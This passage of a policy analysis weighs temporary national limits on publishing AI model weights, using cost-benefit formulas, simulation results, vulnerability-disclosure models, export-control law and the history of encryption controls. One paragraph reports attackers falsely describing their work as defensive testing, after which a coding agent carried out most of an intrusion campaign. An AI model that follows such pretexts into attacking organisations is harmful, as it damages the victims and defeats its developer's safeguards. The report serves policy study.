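If the rule ends on the day the foreign model appears, L equals R. With G and S still at zero, the test is whether H is greater than c, so a two-week delay gets the same result as a two-year delay, although much less is at stake. The length matters once G and S are counted, because a longer delay lets people finish more defences, which raises G, but also gives customers more time to leave, which raises S. A very short delay may also bring too little benefit to justify the fixed cost of writing the rule and testing models.

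The chance that a domestic developer would have published the weights has little effect on whether a limit's benefit exceeds its cost, because the benefit and most of the cost are proportional to that chance.

### What belongs in H and G

H is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It should include only harm that the delay prevents, not harm that it postpones. If criminals need a year after a model's release to learn to use it, a two-month delay may just postpone their attacks by two months.

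H should also subtract the damage that defenders would use the open weights to prevent. Suppose attackers would use the weights to cause $300 million of damage a month, and defenders would use them to prevent $150 million. Withholding the weights then avoids a net $150 million of damage a month. If defenders would prevent more damage than attackers would cause, H is negative, and the rule does harm even if it costs firms nothing.

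G covers harm avoided after the delay ends. If the Glasswing firms kept up their pace, they would disclose about 800 more flaws in 52 extra days before an open release. If attackers would otherwise have exploited one in fifty of those flaws, and each exploited flaw did $10 million of damage, fixing them in time would be worth $160 million. The damage figure is a guess, but G could come close to the $200 million monthly cost in the first example. G excludes fixes that users would have installed before any attack even without the delay.

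### The objection that restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Some security specialists think H is negative. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software with AI before they release it. Defenders may also gain more from a better model. Saxe writes that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. As evidence, Saxe points out that AI able to deceive people has been available for a few years without transforming what attackers do.

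Most of this supports giving defenders wide access to closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, as Saxe recommends. A restriction on publishing weights would still allow that, but it hurts defenders who cannot use a hosted model, like the Hugging Face team whose requests several commercial models refused. Saxe also wants more American open-weight releases, partly because of the risk of leaving that market to others, which is a separate drawback of a restriction.

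Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because the developers watch for abuse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case in which a state-sponsored group did use one. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to China. The operators had falsely described the task to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, and the agent then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped this group, which is a point against such limits. But Anthropic caught the group because it hosted the model, and it could not have done so if the attackers had run the weights on their own machines.

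Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction without supervised alternatives moves AI use to places where nobody can see it. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. These cases show that people get round bans on things that already exist. Nobody can secretly download unpublished weights, though people may turn to foreign open models instead. Gomes thinks subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more users where auditors can see them, and a government could offer these services alongside a restriction.

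The possible loss to defenders is large enough to matter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved more than $2 million per breach on average. If a restriction removed that saving for organisations that together suffer 100 breaches a month, they would lose over $200 million a month, as much as the whole commercial cost in the first example. That estimate is probably far too high for a rule on weights alone, because most security AI does not depend on the newest open model, and organisations that use a lot of it may have better security for other reasons.

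### Commey's model of who waits

The objection depends on how long each group would wait for a substitute. Commey built a mathematical model around this question. It has the three groups described earlier: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and scattered defenders. A laboratory already has a dangerous model and chooses one of four release policies, which Commey compares by their total benefit to society minus the harm:

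- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or gives it only to approved users;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model for a set period before public release;
- safeguarded open release, in which the developer publishes the weights at once with default safeguards;
- minimally restricted open release, in which the developer publishes them at once with few safeguards.

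A national restriction resembles the defender-first window if defenders get early access, and a temporary period of controlled access if they don't.

While the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. As in the earlier formula, each group succeeds at a constant rate, λ_S per year for attackers and λ_D for defenders, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's central values of 0.95 and 0.70 therefore give average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

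To compare the groups, Commey adds up all the future time in which each has a substitute and discounts later years at a rate ρ, so that a year of access soon counts for more than a year of access later. A group that finds a substitute at time T has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. With a constant rate λ, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so expected access is

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

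Access (A) rises with the speed of finding substitutes (λ). Under a restriction, attackers therefore have more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D).

At Commey's central values, with a discount rate of 35% a year, attackers have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90, a difference of about two months. Immediate open release would give both groups 2.86 years, 0.77 more for attackers and 0.95 more for defenders.

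### Why faster attackers do not by themselves justify release

Commey warns against reading this result as a case for open release, partly because the comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly the full 2.86 years. If there are many of them, the harm they do could outweigh what defenders gain.

The same access time can also have different effects for attackers and defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but can do five times as much with the model. After one year, release has added 0.68 units to attackers' capability and 0.61 to defenders'. Attackers gain more even though they were more likely to have a substitute already. A government also cannot reverse a release that turns out badly.

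Release becomes more attractive when attackers find substitutes faster, because withholding the weights then denies them less. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds a rate of substitution above which open release beats controlled access. That threshold does not always exist. If casual misuse is severe enough, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and if the general benefits of openness are large enough, release is better even when substitution is slow.

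The objection is most persuasive when a foreign intelligence service already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights then does nothing to hinder that service but still deprives some domestic defenders of them. In that case, the restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents enough casual misuse and irreversible damage to make up for the defenders' loss.

### Whether defenders finish before the window closes

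Early access protects people only if defenders finish their work before attackers have the capability. Let μ be the monthly rate at which selected defenders complete a defence, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window before public release. In Commey's model, the chance that defenders finish before both events is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the window never closes. The second part lowers that chance to account for the date when it does close.

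Suppose attackers need five months on average to find a substitute and the window lasts five months. If defenders need three months on average, they have about a 58% chance of finishing in time. If they need twelve months, the chance is about 22%.

A longer window would not help the slow defenders much. Doubling it to ten months raises their chance of finishing in time from 22% to 28%, and even an unlimited window raises it to only 29%, because attackers usually find a substitute first. Halving the time the defenders need, from twelve months to six, raises their chance to 38% without lengthening the window. Spending money on testing and installing fixes may therefore protect them more than a longer restriction would.

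These percentages depend heavily on the assumption of constant rates, which fits a foreign developer poorly. If the average wait is five months, a constant rate implies an 18% chance of a substitute in the first month, when a developer that has just started training would have nothing to publish. The assumption also fits defensive work poorly, since writing, testing and installing a fix takes some minimum time. The table shows how the percentages change if the averages stay the same but the timing becomes more predictable.

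| Timing | Defence takes 3 months on average | Defence takes 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rates for both sides | 58% | 22% |
| Substitute arrives after exactly 5 months | 81% | 34% |
| Both take exactly their average time | 100% | 0% |

Commey's formula underestimates the benefit of extra time for short, predictable jobs and overestimates it for long ones. A five-month window is enough for an emergency update that reliably takes three months, but not for a twelve-month project, although parts of that project may protect people before the whole is finished.

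### What the simulation found

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model that includes the general benefits of openness, casual misuse, irreversible losses and the number of defenders each policy reaches. Scores are on an abstract scale, and those closer to zero are better. The table gives each policy's score at Commey's central values and how often it scored best when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

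| Policy | Score at central values | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open release | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open release | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the combinations, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. For minimally restricted release, the shares were 0.5% and 10.6%. Safeguarded release was best most often in every version, but with the wide ranges it led controlled access by only about one percentage point.

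Within the main set, the amount of casual misuse had the largest effect on how often controlled access was best. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when misuse was in the highest quarter. Its share fell from 31.5% when the benefits of openness were smallest to 6.5% when they were largest. When sophisticated attackers found substitutes faster, the share fell by less, from 25.3% to 12.9%. Whether attackers or defenders wait longer may therefore matter less than how many amateurs would misuse the weights and how much everyone else would gain from them, though these two questions get less attention.

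Safeguarded release scores well partly because Commey assumes that its safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse. That seems generous, because an expert can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for amateurs to download. If the safeguards deterred less than about 42% of casual misuse, with Commey's other central values unchanged, safeguarded release would score below controlled access. Before relying on this policy, a government would want to know how quickly copies without safeguards appear and how many people use them.

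### Applying the model to one country's rule

None of Commey's four policies is a one-country restriction that ends when a foreign developer publishes. At the central values, the best defender-first window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey advises against treating it as a recommendation. A foreign developer would probably end such a window much sooner by publishing an equivalent model.

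The model differs most from reality on casual misuse. In the model, controlled access keeps such misuse at 4% of its open-release level for as long as the policy lasts, but amateurs would actually have the capability as soon as a holdout published an equivalent. At Commey's discount rate, the next five months make up about 14% of all discounted future time. If a foreign release makes the restriction ineffective after five months, the restriction can therefore prevent at most about 14% of the casual misuse that permanent control would prevent in the model. The lost benefits of openness shrink in the same way, provided the government then lifts the rule. The stakes are smaller than in the model, but the restriction could still be either better or worse than open release.

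A foreign release makes a restriction less useful, but it also limits the harm to defenders, which critics of restriction tend to overlook. Suppose that theft, distillation and other private routes supply attackers and defenders at Commey's rates, and that a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model after exactly five months. Attackers then wait about 4.1 months on average and defenders about 4.3, a difference of six days. Without the foreign release, the difference would be four and a half months. If attackers have the capability from the first day and defenders have no other route to it, the attackers' lead lasts five months, until the foreign release.

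Commey also assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or does not, but whether a substitute is adequate depends on the attack. Kimi K3 completed a simulated company break-in once in ten attempts but failed to achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 browser flaws. An attacker looking for badly defended companies might find it adequate, but one who wanted to attack browsers would not.

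The break-even rule can allow for partial substitutes. If one foreign model supplies 60% of the harmful capability after two months and another supplies the rest after six months, the restriction gains two full months plus 40% of the next four, so R is 3.6 months. This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to capability, which may be wrong if an attack is useless until every step works.

Commey acknowledges that the model's inputs are invented and lists what nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how many attackers would appear only after a public release, and how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work. Commey also assumed a discount rate of 35% and did not vary it in the simulation. This rate gives lasting effects little weight. A permanent benefit of $1 million a year is worth about $2.9 million at 35%, but would be worth $20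 million at 5%. The simulation is useful for seeing which facts matter, but a government cannot rely on it to choose a policy.

### What the older disclosure models add

Computer security has faced a similar choice for decades. When a researcher finds a software flaw, publishing it early warns users but also helps attackers, while keeping it secret gives the company time to write a fix. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that decides how long to keep the flaw secret and a company that, knowing this deadline, decides when to release its fix.

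A software company pays for fixing a security flaw quickly, but its customers bear much of the damage from a slow fix, so it tends to take longer than is best for society. The prospect of the flaw being published makes the company work faster. Arora and colleagues found that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is generally best. The best deadline gives the company time to write a fix but is short enough to put pressure on it. Researchers who allow the usual 90 days sometimes add another 30.

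Software companies may slow down if they expect a restriction to be extended whenever they are not ready, so an extra month of R may add little to G. Commey's model leaves this out because its defenders work at the same speed however long the window is. A foreign release acts as a deadline that companies cannot negotiate, but they don't know its date in advance. A government could apply pressure itself by attaching dated targets for fixes to any early access.

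Disclosure deadlines work under conditions that AI is weakening. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three: attackers do not already know about the flaw, the company can fix it before attackers rediscover it, and users can install the fix before attackers use it to work out how to exploit the old version. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion by modelling a game between software companies, users and a hacker. Disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws, because secrecy then protects much less. When searching is hard, the update may reveal a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Similarly, withholding a model protects people only while substitutes are hard for attackers to get.

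Landolt and colleagues apply this approach to model releases. In their simulation, an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait about nine weeks for users to install it. When both sides got each new model at the same time, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose by about a quarter and defenders ended up little better off. Faster tools helped attackers sooner because attackers had fewer steps to complete.

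Giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the random variations, depending on which pair of models Landolt and colleagues compared. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. It also did better than withholding the model from everyone. These results support early access for defenders, but give much less support to a restriction without it.

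The 168 days should not be taken as a target. When the simulation had one flaw instead of two, the best head start was only 84 days. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose a weekly cost of delay, which they set at a twentieth of the damage that one fully exposed, exploited flaw does in a week. Their estimates of how well each model finds and exploits flaws came from GPT-5.1 simulating five experts.

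More importantly for a one-country rule, they assume attackers cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere during the head start. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, as Anthropic's tests suggest, attackers had an equivalent model after 143 days, about three and a half weeks before the head start would have ended. Commey's model allows for such a substitute, so it is the better guide here, although it describes the timing badly because it assumes constant rates.

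### Which inputs change the verdict

A rule might prevent $300 million of harm a month, cost $200 million a month, and end after two months, when an equivalent foreign model appears. It would prevent $600 million of harm for $400 million, so it would be worth having. Each row of the table changes this example, and all the amounts are invented.

| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost | Restrict? |
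|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $600 million | $400 million | Yes |
| The government lifts the rule two months late | $600 million | $800 million | No |
| The foreign model arrives after one month, but the rule still runs for two | $300 million | $400 million | No |
| Excluded defenders would have prevented $150 million of harm a month | $300 million | $400 million | No |
| Customers leave permanently, at a cost of $300 million | $600 million | $700 million | No |
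| Customers leave, but defenders finish work worth $300 million | $900 million | $700 million | Yes |
| The model adds a 1-in-2,000 monthly chance of a $1 trillion disaster | $1.6 billion | $400 million | Yes |

Each of the first four changes is within ordinary uncertainty, and any one of them would change the answer from yes to no. The case for government action is weak when a rule passes by so small a margin, especially since firms will certainly pay the costs while the benefits are estimates.

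The last row is different because a rare catastrophe can outweigh all the other harm in the example. A 1-in-2,000 chance each month of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $500 million a month. If the disaster were the only harm that the rule prevented, a monthly chance of 1 in 5,000 would justify the two-month rule. At 1 in 50,000, the expected harm would be $20 million a month, far too little to justify it. No existing evidence can distinguish between these last two probabilities.

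An official could therefore justify almost any restriction by assuming a slightly larger chance of disaster. It is safer to work out the probability of disaster at which the rule breaks even, then ask several independent experts whether the real probability is higher or lower. They should estimate only the risk added by releasing the weights, which excludes plots that would succeed with last year's open model and plots that would fail even with the new one because the plotters lack laboratory skill.

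The experts also need to estimate how much of that risk a delay removes. If the danger would last for ten years after an open release, and nothing else changed, a two-month restriction would avoid less than 2% of it. That may still be worth $400 million. But if the same two months let a government close a gap in DNA screening that it would otherwise leave open, most of the value comes from closing the gap, so the estimate should include the chance that the government does it.

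## Deciding how long a restriction should run and when to lift it

A restriction stops gaining time for a capability once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, but its burdens continue until the government lifts it. The government is likely to lift it late unless the restriction's own terms prevent that. Someone has to notice the foreign model, test it and sign an order, and an official has more to fear from a disaster after lifting a restriction than from complaints about keeping it. A government should therefore decide how a restriction will end before imposing it.

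### Ways to set the end date

The simplest design is a fixed waiting period. The developer submits the finished weights and may publish them after, say, 90 days. Officials have little to track except the date, though someone still has to decide which models are dangerous enough to wait. The period should start only when the developer submits the final version. Otherwise, a company could register an early version and keep training it. The weakness of this design is that 90 days is a guess. If a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model in the third week, the American model is withheld for another ten weeks with no benefit.

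A licence can instead depend on tested capability. Before a developer publishes a model, CAISI or an independent laboratory tests it with its safeguards removed, and the developer needs permission only if the model scores above a threshold. The testers also have to give the best open models the same tests, because a threshold below those models' scores would hold back models no more dangerous than those anyone can download. A threshold that is sensible at first becomes too low as open models improve.

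Defining the capability is hard too. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, recounts how a 41-country export-control group tried to control "intrusion software" in 2013. The definition also covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and companies objected. Still, a rule that names a capability avoids the mistake of the June 2026 directive, which, according to the same commentary, named two Anthropic models and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale although it had broadly similar hacking skill.

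A licensing system also needs a deadline for the agency's decision, because an agency that never answers an application has in effect banned the release. If the agency misses the deadline, a short extension that a senior official has to sign and explain would be safer than automatic approval. Automatic approval would work for ordinary goods, but it's a poor default for model weights because nobody can recall them after release.

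With defender-first access, selected defenders get the model for a set number of weeks before the developer publishes it. Someone independent should count the fixes that users have installed, preferably every month. Counting the flaws found would greatly overstate progress, since open-source projects have not yet patched most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. This design fails if defenders do little with their head start, because the government must then either reward them with more time or let the developer release a model that defenders are not ready for. I would be wary of any extension that is not tied to a particular fix and the date it will reach users.

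A rule can also lapse when a foreign equivalent appears. This option fits the argument for restriction best but needs the most difficult measurement. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, and CAISI published its assessment 20 days later, so three weeks is a realistic target for a prepared laboratory. Testers could save time by starting on a hosted version during a pause like Z.ai's two-week hold.

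Agreeing on the result may take longer than running the tests. Anthropic's tests and Epoch AI's cyber index, for example, point to different conclusions about whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. A developer that wanted to publish would cite Anthropic's result, and an official who wanted to keep the rule would cite Epoch's. The rule should therefore name the tests, the passing score and the tester in advance.

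The table compares three rules for an American model that is ready to publish today. It assumes officials take a month to confirm a foreign equivalent. Each cell gives the months of delay gained, then the months the rule runs.

| First foreign equivalent | Fixed three-month wait | Lapses on a foreign equivalent | Lapses on an equivalent or after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 2 gained, 3 run | 2 gained, 3 run | 2 gained, 3 run |
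| After 5 months | 3 gained, 3 run | 5 gained, 6 run | 5 gained, 6 run |
| After 14 months | 3 gained, 3 run | 14 gained, 15 run | 6 gained, 6 run |

A restriction with no time limit delays release the longest, but it can hold a model back until the model is worthless to its developer. A six-month restriction, renewable only if officials publish new evidence, would make them justify a longer delay.

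Officials also have to decide whether to keep the rule during the month of testing. Suppose it prevents $300 million of harm a month and costs $200 million. If the foreign model proves equivalent, keeping the rule during the test wastes $200 million. If the model is not equivalent, and a true equivalent is three months away, lifting the rule at once gives up three months of net benefit, or $300 million. Keeping the rule is therefore better on average only if the chance of equivalence is below 60%. If the rule also prevents the 1-in-2,000 monthly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, that threshold rises to 90%. A government should therefore demand stronger proof of equivalence when the possible harm is greater, though it rarely needs certainty.

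### Foreign availability in American export law

Export officials have long faced the same problem. They call it foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get a controlled item from a source outside the control. The old rules are a useful model for a release restriction, even if it is not an export control.

Under the former Export Administration Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, national security controls that the United States maintained alone expired after six months. The government could renew them for up to six months at a time if the Secretary of Commerce had found that the controlled items were not available from foreign sources. It could renew them twice if the President was negotiating for other countries to join. Before each renewal, the President had to give Congress specific reasons.

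Congress repealed most of that act in 2018. Its replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The new act states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. It requires the Commerce Department to set up a process for judging whether a comparable foreign item defeats a control. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but that wording does not require the department to end the control.

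For emerging technologies that are essential to national security, the U.S. Code requires officials to consider foreign development, the effect of controls on development in the United States, and how well controls limit the technology's spread abroad. They must also let the public comment. The Commerce Department can act faster through interim controls, such as telling a particular company that it needs a licence. The State Department must propose that other countries adopt the control, and if the relevant international group has not done so after three years, the responsible agency may review whether the United States should keep the control on its own. Three years is far too long to wait for that review in the case of AI models, since the longest lag Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models is 14 months.

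The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the detailed procedure. A foreign item counts if it is actually available, comes from a non-American source, exists in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and is of comparable quality. If the Secretary finds that an item meets all four criteria, the licence requirement ends unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. After an override, the President must negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to remove the alternative source.

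Because anyone can download a published model, only quality is likely to be in dispute for open weights. The definition of comparable quality includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, so if a restriction is aimed at hacking, models should be compared on hacking skill, not general ability.

The procedure is too slow to copy unchanged. When a company claims foreign availability, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. If an assessment of GLM-5.3 had begun the day Z.ai released the weights, the deadline would have been 28 December, and newer models could have made the question irrelevant by then. The regulation is also outdated. It suggests foreign manufacturers' brochures and photographs as evidence, and still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries.

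### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption is the closest historical precedent, because the United States restricted exports of software that foreign companies could also write. Before 1983, every export of encryption needed an individual State Department licence. The government then loosened the rules in stages, and in 1992 it agreed to ease exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. The 56-bit keys of the then widely used Data Encryption Standard (DES) had 65,536 times as many.

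The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that export controls on strong encryption were meant to delay its spread and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign communications, but they valued delay for the intelligence they could collect in the meantime.

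The National Research Council concluded that export controls had had a "nontrivial impact" on the worldwide spread of encryption. It said the controls could slow the spread of products but not contain knowledge, and that wide use was inevitable in the long run. The controls had also made strong encryption harder for American businesses to get, although the law did not restrict its use at home. The council wanted policy to support broad use of encryption. Tech Monitor reported that the council recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and raising that threshold periodically as technology advanced.

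By 1999, at least 512 foreign companies were already making or distributing encryption products, whose average quality was comparable to that of American ones. Many products still came from abroad in 2016, when The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* reported a count of at least 865 from 55 countries, more than 500 of them from outside the United States.

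President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. Commerce normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but his order (*Title 3 CFR 13026*) set that duty aside. Clinton declared that encryption exports could harm national security even when such products existed, and that the government could not discuss the evidence publicly without revealing secrets. Earlier that year, the 13 members of the research council's committee who had security clearances had concluded that a reasonable public debate did not need the classified details.

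Until 1998, the administration supported encryption stronger than 56 bits only if a third party held a spare key for the authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. That was more than three years after the committee recommended relaxing the restrictions.

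The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary treats this history as proof that governments can control chips but not files. The committee was less absolute and found that the controls caused a real delay. But intelligence agencies benefited from that delay without anyone else doing extra work, whereas much of the lasting benefit of a release restriction depends on defenders using the time. The encryption case is therefore better evidence that one country can slow a technology than that slowing it is worthwhile.

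William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, is more pessimistic in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He lists encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. He thinks uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, but sees no clearly better choice than for the United States to "run faster".

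### Current proposals

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer describes three congressional proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, so it is the closest of the three to a capability licence. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and permit limits on how fast capabilities grow.

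Whether these powers apply to open weights depends on how the final texts define a covered model and a release. An approval rule would restrict the release of weights if publishing them counted as a release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then a model that alarmed Congress when it passed the bill could well have a foreign open equivalent.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory risk review should cover open-weight models and that those that fail it should be banned. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* would block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only when product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard suits a short restriction, but a government may have to act before such evidence exists.

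The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour that would give developers antitrust protection in exchange for openly releasing model weights on a schedule. A published schedule would help officials estimate how much delay a restriction gains, because they would know roughly when each domestic model was due for release.

Other writers would put controls elsewhere. Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control, including limits tied to the computing power used for training and controls on access to hosted models, because people will get around any single one. Controls on computing power might lengthen the foreign lag, but controls on hosted models do not affect models that people have already downloaded.

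Tiered release would impose stricter conditions on more capable models. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Their test is whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions", so better defences could justify releasing its weights openly even if no foreign equivalent had appeared. A one-country restriction should also allow for that, because there may be little reason to keep waiting once hospitals and software makers have finished the work that the delay was for.

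Any American licensing rule could also face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption rules, and Judge Patel held that licensing encryption software was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The government relaxed the rules before the appeals court reached a final decision. Vagle leaves open whether model weights count as speech, but short deadlines, published criteria and quick access to a court would make a restriction easier to defend and help stop it from outlasting its purpose.

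### Signs that a restriction is working or should end

Officials could review these signs every month and whenever a foreign developer announces a strong model. A confirmed foreign equivalent is enough on its own to end the rule for that capability. For the other warning signs, officials may first need to narrow the rule or give defenders better access.

| What to check | Reason to continue | Reason to end or change the rule |
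|---|---|---|
| Foreign open models | None reaches the restricted capability in independent tests | One reaches it, or someone leaks equivalent weights |
| Domestic developers | At least one would publish a covered model now | None would, so the rule is gaining no time |
| Threshold | It covers only models more dangerous than any public one | It catches models no more dangerous than those people can download |
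| Defensive work | Users are installing fixes faster than they would without the delay | Defenders keep missing their targets, or have finished |
| Defenders' access | Hospitals and small firms can use the model or an adequate alternative | They are waiting, or turning to weaker foreign models |
| Attackers | Most still lack the capability | Those the rule was meant to delay already have a substitute |
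| Domestic firms | Costs are close to the forecast | Developers cancel open models, or customers leave for good |
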